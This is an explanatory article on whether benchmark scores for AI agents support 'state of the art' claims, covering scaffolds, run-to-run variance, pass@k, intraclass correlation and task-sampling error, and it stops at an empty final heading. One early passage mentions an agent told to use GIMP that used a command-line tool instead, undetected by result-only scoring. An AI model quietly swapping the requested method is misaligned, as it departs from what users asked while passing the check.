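# Benchmark claims about agentic and multimodal AI systems: when a score supports "state of the art"

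## What a state-of-the-art claim says

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A developer who calls a system "state of the art" means it does better than every other system on a named task or ability, and usually offers one benchmark score as proof. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which announces two new models, applies the phrase to "personal and professional agentic tasks".

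Many state-of-the-art claims now concern agents, which are models that act in several steps, calling tools or operating software, and react to the results. A multimodal system takes in images, video, audio or screens as well as text. A program that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen is both an agent and a multimodal system, and developers have put growing weight on this ability. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a comparison of how fast such agents work, several recent releases have reported scores above the human level on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark.

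### One task, from instruction to verdict

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version of the benchmark, which has 369 tasks on an ordinary Linux desktop with a browser, an office suite, an image editor and a few other programs. In one task, the user has downloaded an episode of *Friends* to practise listening and wants the subtitles removed from the video and saved in the same folder as subtitles.srt.

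The benchmark software starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) from a stored snapshot, so that every system starts with the same files and open windows. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot. It answers with a short piece of code, for example a click at the point (300, 540) on the screen. The virtual machine executes the code, the screen changes, and the agent receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task done, declares it infeasible, or runs out of steps (15 in the 2024 experiments). An agent built on GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, solved the subtitle task. It placed the video player on the left half of the screen and a command window on the right, then typed one command to remove the subtitles from the video and another to save them.

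A script then scores the result. One function fetches the relevant items from the final state of the machine, and another compares them with the expected result. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data and checks for Amazon's. The score is normally 1 or 0, though some scripts award a fraction for partial success. The score often doesn't depend on how the agent reached the result. In another task, the agent was asked to use the image editor GIMP to extract a few seconds of video, but it used a command-line tool instead. A script that checks only the finished clip would not detect the substitution.

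A run is one pass of a system through all the tasks of a benchmark. The score is the average verdict:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Here xᵢ is the verdict on task i and n is the number of tasks. In OSWorld, one task is worth about 0.27 percentage points. The average doesn't show which tasks an agent passed. Thirty of the 369 tasks ask for something impossible, and the correct response is to declare them infeasible. An agent that declared every task infeasible without trying it would therefore have scored 30/369, or 8.1%. In the 2024 paper, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored less than that.

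The scaffold (many sources say "harness") is the software between the model and the computer. It sets the model's prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules, and the model can access only what the scaffold passes on from the computer. In the 2024 experiments, the scaffold showed the model only the three most recent observations and actions.

### Four statements in one

The claim "system A is state of the art on benchmark B" contains four statements:

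1. A's score is a good estimate of how A performs on tasks of this kind.
2. A's lead over the next system is real.
3. The testers gave both systems the same test.
4. The lead belongs to A's model and not to the software around it.

They need different evidence, and an announcement that supports one of them may offer nothing for the rest.

A score is an estimate of how large a share of all the tasks the benchmark stands for system A would solve. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments and borrow their standards from psychological testing. They give three conditions that together justify the estimate: the system is independent of the test data (for instance, its developers did not train it on them), the tasks are independent random draws from the wider population, and there are enough tasks. Testing agents also requires repeated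 runs, because the same system does not solve exactly the same tasks each time.

The scoring scripts also need checking. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, using two language models as judges and two groups of people who reviewed 104 of the attempts. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Of the 57 OSWorld attempts, 8 were valid solutions that the scripts had rejected, and 2 more were at broken tasks, one of which required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. If OSWorld's 17.5% error rate held for a system scoring 80%, about 3.5 of its 20 missing points would be due to benchmark errors. The share could be higher for a strong system, because even a better agent would still fail the broken tasks. The audit covered only recorded failures,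 so it doesn't show how many passes were undeserved.

Evidence that a lead is real comes from the spread of both systems' scores and, better still, from a paired comparison, which compares the two systems task by task. A lead can be real even when the scores are poor estimates, because errors that affect both systems equally cancel out in the difference. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a well-known case in which researchers used the original method to collect a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. This is reassuring about leaderboards in general, but less so about those for agents, because a small gap between neighbouring systems is much harder to establish on few tasks. ImageNet had 1,000 classes with roughly 100 test images each, while the agent benchmark OSWorld has 369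 tasks.

To show that both systems were given the same test, a developer needs records of the prompts, the step limit, the number of attempts, the benchmark version, and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers. The tasks can differ too. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. Scores can also depend heavily on the input a model receives. In the original OSWorld results, GPT-4V solved 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. Comparing one system's score from screenshots alone with another's score with the tree added could therefore show a lead of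 almost seven points even if the systems were equally capable.

A typical announcement compares two systems that differ in both model and scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold produced the lead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among leading models does. They accept comparisons that run all models in one specified scaffold, or that run every model in several scaffolds and report how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Using one scaffold takes fewer runs, but the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold, which may suit one model better than another.

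### The step to a general ability

Readers often go further than the claim and conclude that the system that leads on OSWorld is the best at using computers. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to this kind of inference in principle, arguing that a benchmark is specific, finite and tied to a context, so it cannot represent something as open-ended as "language understanding". They do not deny that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

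Freiesleben and Zezulka are less pessimistic, and divide the step into parts that evidence can address. Extending a result to other benchmarks requires results on those benchmarks. Extending it to an ability requires an argument that the tasks and scoring rule capture what people mean by that ability. Basing a decision on the score also requires showing that the score reflects what the decision-maker values, that acting on it is fair to the groups affected, and that it does no wider harm.

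XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark whose tasks are short and seldom involve more than one or two applications. The same model completed 20.6% of 108 longer workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks. In one, an expense claim, the agent has to read noisy receipts, notice an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The agents mostly handled the clicking well, but they lost track of constraints, missed information that came in during the task, and guessed when they should have asked.

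The fall from 83.5% to 20.6% somewhat overstates the difference, because pass-or-fail scoring is harsher on a long task, where one mistake at the end means failure after an hour of correct work. With partial credit, the model scored 54.8%. Still, nobody could have predicted either score from the 83.5%.

The step is sometimes justified. In one study that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, 16 ImageNet models kept almost exactly the same order on other image-classification tasks. A reader could have relied on the ranking for those tasks, but not on the percentages. For agents, a developer would have to show that rankings also hold across tasks, which requires results from more than one benchmark.

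### Three readings of one number

People also disagree, mostly without noticing, about what a score describes. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three readings. Researchers who compare models across papers treat the score as a property of the model. People who follow the field treat it as a sign of progress on the benchmark. A company deciding what to deploy treats it as a property of the whole agent, including its scaffold and tools. These readers take the 83.5% to show, respectively, how good Claude Opus 4.8 is, how far computer use has come since 2024, and how often this agent will finish a job of this type.

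Zhang and colleagues think only the reading about the whole agent is well-defined, because the testers ran a whole agent. That seems right for claims about the model but a little strict for claims about the field. The best agent in 2024 solved 12.24% of the OSWorld tasks, and the people whom Xie and colleagues tested solved 72.36%. Step limits, scaffolds and the tasks themselves have changed since, so the agents' rise to 83.5% doesn't measure anything exactly. But changed conditions alone are unlikely to explain a rise of about seventy points, and for someone asking whether desktop agents have improved, better scaffolds are part of the improvement. The objection is more serious when someone concludes from a three-point gap that one laboratory's model has overtaken another's.

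### How one best number became the habit

The practice grew out of a funding problem. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work the US defence research agency DARPA supported, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Promises of this kind came to little, and after budget cuts the agency's staff had to judge whether anyone was making progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA responded in the late 1980s with the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building a system, and a score on data that the builders had not seen. A single score per team was useful to a funder comparing rivals. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that on a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark, the leading AI methods failed to beat simple statistical ones.

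Academic researchers took up the same pattern. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online, and how the community came to rank learning algorithms by their results on the test portion. ImageNet made this kind of ranking famous. In 2012 a neural network beat its competitors on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points, and reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. But when only a record score earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods", according to the researchers Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025).

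Warnings about relying on a single score are common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied programs that learn by trial and error. They trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the random seed, which determines a program's chance choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the results differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so a researcher could have reported an improvement even though the algorithm had not changed. They also noted that some papers reported only the best few of several trials.

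*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that a method's best score depends on how many settings researchers try. If one trial scores at most v with probability P, then n independent trials all score at most v with probability Pⁿ, so the expected best score rises with n even though the method stays the same. For example, if one setting in ten would beat a given score, 20 tries will beat it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The number of tries can also change which method scores higher: on a sentence sentiment task, a simple statistical method had the higher expected best score when researchers tried fewer than 10 settings, and a neural network did when they tried more. Of 50 papers drawn at random from a large language-processing conference in 2018, none reported everything that *Show Your Work* recommended. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang,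 Lee and colleagues, 2020) later proved that the 2019 paper's estimate of the expected best score was biased and supplied an unbiased one, but the expected best score still depends on the number of tries.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied Atari 100k, a video game benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error. They found that conclusions from average scores alone differed substantially from those of a fuller statistical analysis, and asked researchers to report intervals instead of single values.

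Those studies dealt largely with random variation in training, which researchers can measure only by training again. With today's agents, much of the variation arises while the trained model works through the tasks, and repeating a run costs far less than retraining a large model.

More people now rely on state-of-the-art claims. Epoch AI says that AI researchers, decision makers and the general public use benchmark results to judge the state of AI, and Zhang and colleagues say these results inform decisions about which models to fund, which lines of research to expand and which agents to deploy. These readers need different parts of the claim to be true. An investor who backs a laboratory for the quality of its models needs to know whether the model or the scaffold produced the lead. This doesn't have to matter to a hospital buying a finished agent, provided that the hospital gets the same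 scaffold and its own tasks resemble those in the test.

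## Why the same system scores differently each time

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran one agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests check each fix to a real software project. They used the same settings each time and set the software to avoid random choices. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, still scored 19.8% in its worst run and 25.2% in its best, so a developer who ran it only once could have published either number.

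Run-to-run variance is the spread of scores when the same system repeats the same tasks under the same settings. It begins with how a language model generates text.

### Temperature

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for every token that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the software is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention temperature 0 means always taking the token with the highest score. Developers often recommend a temperature above 0. For the three models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the suggested settings were 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0.

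### Rounding errors at temperature 0

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, when the output should always be the same. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of additions can change a sum. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

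If the order never changed, the rounding error would be the same every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab for why the order changes. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The routines on its graphics chips split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A user who repeats a request a minute later can therefore get slightly different numbers, even if the calculation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the differences then spread through the model's layers and from each token to the next.

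This is usually harmless, because the leading token is ahead by far more than the rounding error. But when two tokens are almost tied, the error can swap them, and the rest of the text can then change, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. An agent that writes thousands of tokens per task has many chances to reach a near-tie.

Engineers can remove some of this variation. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab has supplied routines whose results don't depend on the batch, and developers of serving software have begun to adopt them. The number and type of chips and the numerical precision can still change a model's output.

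Even a perfectly repeatable run would show only one path through each task, and a trivial change to the prompt might have led to another. Bjarnason and colleagues cite experiments in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capitalization changed performance substantially. Repeatability makes a score easier to check without making it a better estimate of the system's usual performance.

### Changes outside the model

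An agent's score also depends on its surroundings. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists these sources of variation: ambiguous instructions, slow or unstable web services, rules for retries and timeouts, and scoring by approximate matching. In the paper's experiments, an agent had 120 seconds per question and a timeout counted as a wrong answer, so a slow search service could lower the score.

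A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) compared coding agents on hosted models. They fixed every agent's version and every model's name, but they could not control the provider's software build, load or routing, and they note that no team using a hosted model can.

The same finished work can score differently when it is judged again. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how much agents can speed up existing programs, judged the same submissions twice, and ten switched between correct and incorrect. Seven of these produced numbers within the permitted tolerance in only one of the two judgments, and the other three failed to run in one of them. Differences between repeated judgments accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, but three runs are too few to estimate that share precisely.

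### Two runs that part at token 94

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so one different token can change the rest of the output. The effect is larger for an agent, because its output includes commands, and different commands return different information.

Bjarnason and colleagues compare two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to change the class that splits long lists into pages in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run correctly guessed which file contained the class and searched only that file, while the second searched the whole directory and examined the code more widely. The first run failed because it put the new method in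 the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second put the method in the right place and passed.

The researchers attribute the opposite outcomes to the early split. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it. Both runs found the right file, and the mistake that made the first run fail came later, when it inserted the method. Testing the explanation would require restarting the model many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates. The case does show that two runs at temperature 0 can start identically and end in opposite verdicts.

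Repeated runs of the same system normally diverge early. In one set of runs at temperature 1.0, the median first difference came at token 5, and lowering the temperature to 0 only delayed it to token 56. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because a difference has more time to grow, but they didn't compare tasks of different lengths.

### Sixty thousand attempts

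The full study covers Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming) and Devstral-2 (a larger programming model from the French company Mistral). The researchers ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, the suggested one and 0. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores across the ten runs, in percentage points.

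| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

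The standard deviations run from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

Temperature 0 does not reduce the spread in any row, and the spread is larger in four of the six. The increase may be chance, since a standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. But the results don't suggest that temperature 0 makes agents' scores steadier, and it can change what the test measures. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym.

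### Solved once, solved on average, solved every time

Repeated runs allow three different summaries. Suppose a system makes m attempts at each of N tasks and solves task i in cᵢ of them. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. Then:

pass@1 = (1/N) Σ cᵢ/m

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ C(cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)

pass@1 is the expected share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and with several runs it equals the average of their scores. pass@k is the expected share solved at least once in k attempts. The fraction in its formula is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the m, are all failures. pass^k is the expected share solved in all of k attempts. A task that the system solved in 4 of 10 attempts adds 0.40 to the sum for pass@1, 0.83 to the sum for pass@3 and 0.03 to the sum for pass^3.

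DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, scored 34.4% on pass@1, 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5. All three scores come from the same attempts, so a developer who compared its own pass@5 with a rival's pass@1 could show an 18.5-point lead even if the two systems were identical.

If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 1 − 0.656⁵, or 88%, and pass^5 would be 0.344⁵, or 0.5%. The measured values are much closer together, so the agent must solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

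The study's introduction and conclusion also include a figure of 24.9 points, which in the results section is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. It is described in the introduction and conclusion as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but that can't be right, because the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 for DeepSWE-preview is 37.4 points.

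### How many runs a lead requires

If two equally good systems each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the study, and each runs once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. In 95% of cases, the gap will be no more than 1.96 × 2.1, or about 4 points. About a third of such pairs will differ by 2 points or more, and about one in six by 3 points or more, which would make one system look better than the other.

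More runs narrow the spread. The average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, an observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. A real difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because chance lowers it as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance of detection (the test's "power"), the real difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

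δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs each system needs:

n = 2σ²(z for significance + z for power)²/δ²

With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, this is 2 × 2.25 × 7.84/4 = 8.8, so each system needs 9 runs. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each system (35.3 rounded up), because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. A 3-point lead, which is more typical of an announcement, takes 4. The spread matters just as much. For a 1-point gain, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate 8 runs at σ = 0.7 and 51 at σ = 1.8.

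These counts assume that scores follow a bell curve, which the researchers' checks broadly supported, and that σ is known. They also cover only variation between runs on the same tasks. Choosing different tasks would add task-sampling error, which more runs can't remove.

Much of the luck on individual tasks cancels out over a benchmark of 500 tasks, but not when a company tries out agents on one job of its own. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. They scored each result by the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent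 came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

### Stable totals, unstable tasks

An agent can score about the same on two runs while solving different tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development agents, compared two runs at temperature 0 whose first attempts should have been identical. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. If each switch is equally likely to go either way, the gains and losses mostly cancel, leaving a typical net change of √113, or about 11 tasks (1.1 points).

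*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) found the same pattern after running one coding agent five times on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. The agent's overall quality index, which averages an automatic pass rate with five ratings by a language model, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and user passed the automatic checks in some runs and failed them in others. That inconsistency is acceptable when comparing averages, but not for a user who needs one particular job done.

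If a system solves task i with probability pᵢ, its pass-or-fail result on that task has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is 0.25 for an even chance and 0 for a task that the system always or never solves. If the results vary independently and w is their average variance over all N tasks, the standard deviation of the score is √(w/N). On 500 tasks with even chances, it would be 2.2 percentage points. A server fault that affects many tasks at once would increase it.

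### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting a measure of consistency beside the score. The intraclass correlation, which comes from research on the reliability of measurements, compares two kinds of variance:

ICC = b/(b + w)

Here b is the variance in success rate between tasks, and w is the variance within tasks, as above. The value is near 1 when the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, and near 0 when it depends almost entirely on luck.

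In one study, search agents attempted each question from two benchmarks 64 times. GAIA has three levels of questions that call for reasoning and tools, and FRAMES asks for facts that an agent must gather from several documents (only 50 of its 824 questions were used). On GAIA, GPT-4o with web search had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.56 at level 1 and 0.30 at level 3, while GPT-5 with web search had 0.77 and 0.63. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had a lower ICC than GPT-4o, 0.50 against 0.74, even though it scored higher, 77.3% against 63.5%.

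The ICC can change even when the agent's consistency on each task doesn't, because b depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. If an agent solves every task 10% of the time, w is 0.09, b is 0, and the ICC is 0. If half of those tasks are replaced with easier ones that it solves 90% of the time, w is still 0.09 because the agent is just as erratic on each task, but b rises to 0.16 and the ICC to 0.64.

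This affects the GAIA results. Figures from Mustahsan and colleagues imply that GPT-4o was less erratic on the hard level 3 questions than at level 1, with a within-task variance of about 0.04 against 0.08. They still call single runs at level 3 essentially unreliable, because randomness accounts for 70% of the variance there. That share is high because the agent failed nearly all the level 3 questions, scoring 6.6%, which left little variance between tasks. On FRAMES, by contrast, GPT-5 was more erratic, with a within-task variance of 0.09 against 0.06.

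The researchers also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC improves too, which seems too strict. GPT-5's lead of almost 14 points on the FRAMES questions is averaged over 64 attempts at each question, so run-to-run luck can't explain it. The ICC is useful for comparing the consistency of two agents on the same tasks, preferably alongside w, as the researchers recommend. ICCs from different benchmarks can't be compared.

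### Agents that work through a screen

Scores on long on-screen tasks can vary widely between attempts by the same system. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 106 tasks in real business software, most of them more than 100 steps long, and gives partial credit for checkpoints. In three attempts at a task involving a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

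The software started from the same state in each run, so the researchers look for the cause in the agent's choices. They describe how small differences, such as which application the agent opens first or whether it retries a failed step, can lead it down another path. An agent that uses 50 steps on the wrong path may not have enough steps left to finish. These cases are illustrations and are probably among the more dramatic. Across four models, keeping the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by roughly 8 points, which better indicates the usual size of the effect.

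In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) found that scores varied widely when they repeated the training, but hardly at all when they retested the same trained model. They retrained a computer-use agent to correct specific mistakes, then checked whether it chose the right action on stored screenshots. In five training runs, the agent clicked the right button on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screenshots. They calculate that, with this much variation, a single comparison would make a real 7.7-point improvement look like a decline 33% to 44% of the time.

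That warning concerns claims that a training method works, whereas a developer announcing a finished model has only one trained model to test. The steadiness on single screenshots also doesn't extend to whole tasks, where differences can build up. When Sahu and Pandey tested complete tasks, the same configuration succeeded five times out of five and then zero times out of five. The server had been reloading the model before every attempt, and the results became stable once it kept the model loaded.

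### When one run is enough

With n = 1, the formula for the number of runs gives a smallest detectable lead of about four standard deviations, which is 6 points at σ = 1.5 and 3 points at σ = 0.7. One run of each system is therefore enough to detect a large lead, provided that someone has measured σ on the same benchmark with similar systems, since σ can't be estimated from a single run.

Scores vary much more between runs for some models than for others. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on web applications whose requirements keep changing, repeated its full evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The grades of the last two differed by only 0.001, so their order is not meaningful. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a sixfold difference is large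 enough to take seriously.

How much scores vary between runs also depends on what success requires. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve on published scientific models. One improvement came mainly from swapping in a stronger base model, and it appeared in every run. Another depended on finding a non-obvious way to reformulate the training objective, which the agent did in only two of four runs.

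Variance also shrinks when a system solves nearly every task, because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is small for a task it almost always solves. *cua-speedrun* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, scored 90.8 ± 1.8% over five runs on 50 OSWorld tasks. Each task is worth 2 points, so the standard deviation was less than one task. But the leads between systems also shrink near the top of a benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on the same tasks, a lead of 0.8 points, which is less than half of that standard deviation.

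## How benchmark size limits what a lead can show

Most state-of-the-art claims are about the whole range of tasks a benchmark represents, and a different selection of those tasks would have given a different score. On many benchmarks in current use, this task-sampling error is larger than the leads that developers announce.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts by supposing that the tasks in a benchmark are random draws from a very large population of similar tasks. Say a system would solve a share p of that population. Its verdict on one random task is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the variance of that verdict is

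p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent verdicts add up, so the sum of n verdicts has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error, the typical distance between the score and p, is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Testers don't know the true success rate, p, so they use the measured score in its place to calculate the standard error. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors. If testers repeatedly drew new benchmarks of the same size, the score plus or minus its margin would contain p about 95% of the time. A score of 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points and a margin of 9.8 points.

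The table gives the margin for one run at three scores. The counts for ZeroBench (hard questions about images), the public part of ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) and ERQA (spatial reasoning for robots) come from Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests work on a command line. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced it in *Benchmarks as Software* by repairing 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with images.

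| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin at 50% | Margin at 80% | Margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | ±10.4 | ±8.3 | ±4.5 |
| ZeroBench (main questions) | 100 | ±9.8 | ±7.8 | ±4.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (public set) | 120 | ±8.9 | ±7.2 | ±3.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ±7.0 | ±5.6 | ±3.0 |
| OSWorld | 369 | ±5.1 | ±4.1 | ±2.2 |
| ERQA | 400 | ±4.9 | ±3.9 | ±2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.4 | ±3.5 | ±1.9 |
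| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | ±2.4 | ±1.9 | ±1.0 |

Halving a margin takes four times as many tasks. At a score of 80%, a margin of one point would take about 6,150 tasks, more than three times as many as the largest benchmark in the table has. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on the 369 tasks of OSWorld-Verified has a margin of 3.8 points. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026 all scored between 76% and 80%, a range of 3.6 points. A score in the middle of that range has a margin of 3.6 points.

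These margins are probably too small for claims about a wider population of tasks, because nobody draws benchmark tasks at random. Developers write the tasks they can think of and keep those a script can score. If that makes the tasks easier or tidier than real work, the score is off by an amount that can't be calculated from n.

### Why more runs stop helping

A score varies for two reasons: the benchmark could have contained other tasks, and the system could have had other luck on the same tasks. Let pᵢ be the system's chance of solving task i. With N tasks and K runs,

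Var(score) = Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(NK)

The task term, Var(pᵢ)/N, contains the variance between tasks, and the run term, E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(NK), contains the variance within tasks. These variances are the b and w of the intraclass correlation. They add up to p(1 − p), so with one run per task the formula gives the same standard error as before.

Only the run term contains K. With N = 100, Var(pᵢ) = 0.15 and E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = 0.10, one run has a variance of 0.25/100 and a standard error of 5.0 points. Five runs reduce the variance to (0.15 + 0.02)/100 and the standard error to 4.1 points. With unlimited runs, the standard error would still be √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points.

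*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the games company Roblox, tested 13 models on 84 game-building tasks, running each task 16 times per model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 51.7% on average, with a standard error of 4.9 points. A single run would have had a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the other fifteen runs reduced it by little more than half a point. Going by these two standard errors, Var(pᵢ) was about 0.20 and E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] about 0.05. The model nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others, so repeated runs had little variation to average out.

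Meta averaged its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results over 15 attempts at each task. With the variances from the example above, that would reduce the standard error on 89 tasks from 5.3 points to 4.2. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 4.1.

Lowering the temperature can even make an average over several runs less precise. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here Var(pᵢ) is 1/12 and the run term, E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The run term falls to 0, but Var(pᵢ) triples to 1/4. The score from one run is therefore as uncertain as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces that uncertainty.

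### When only these tasks matter

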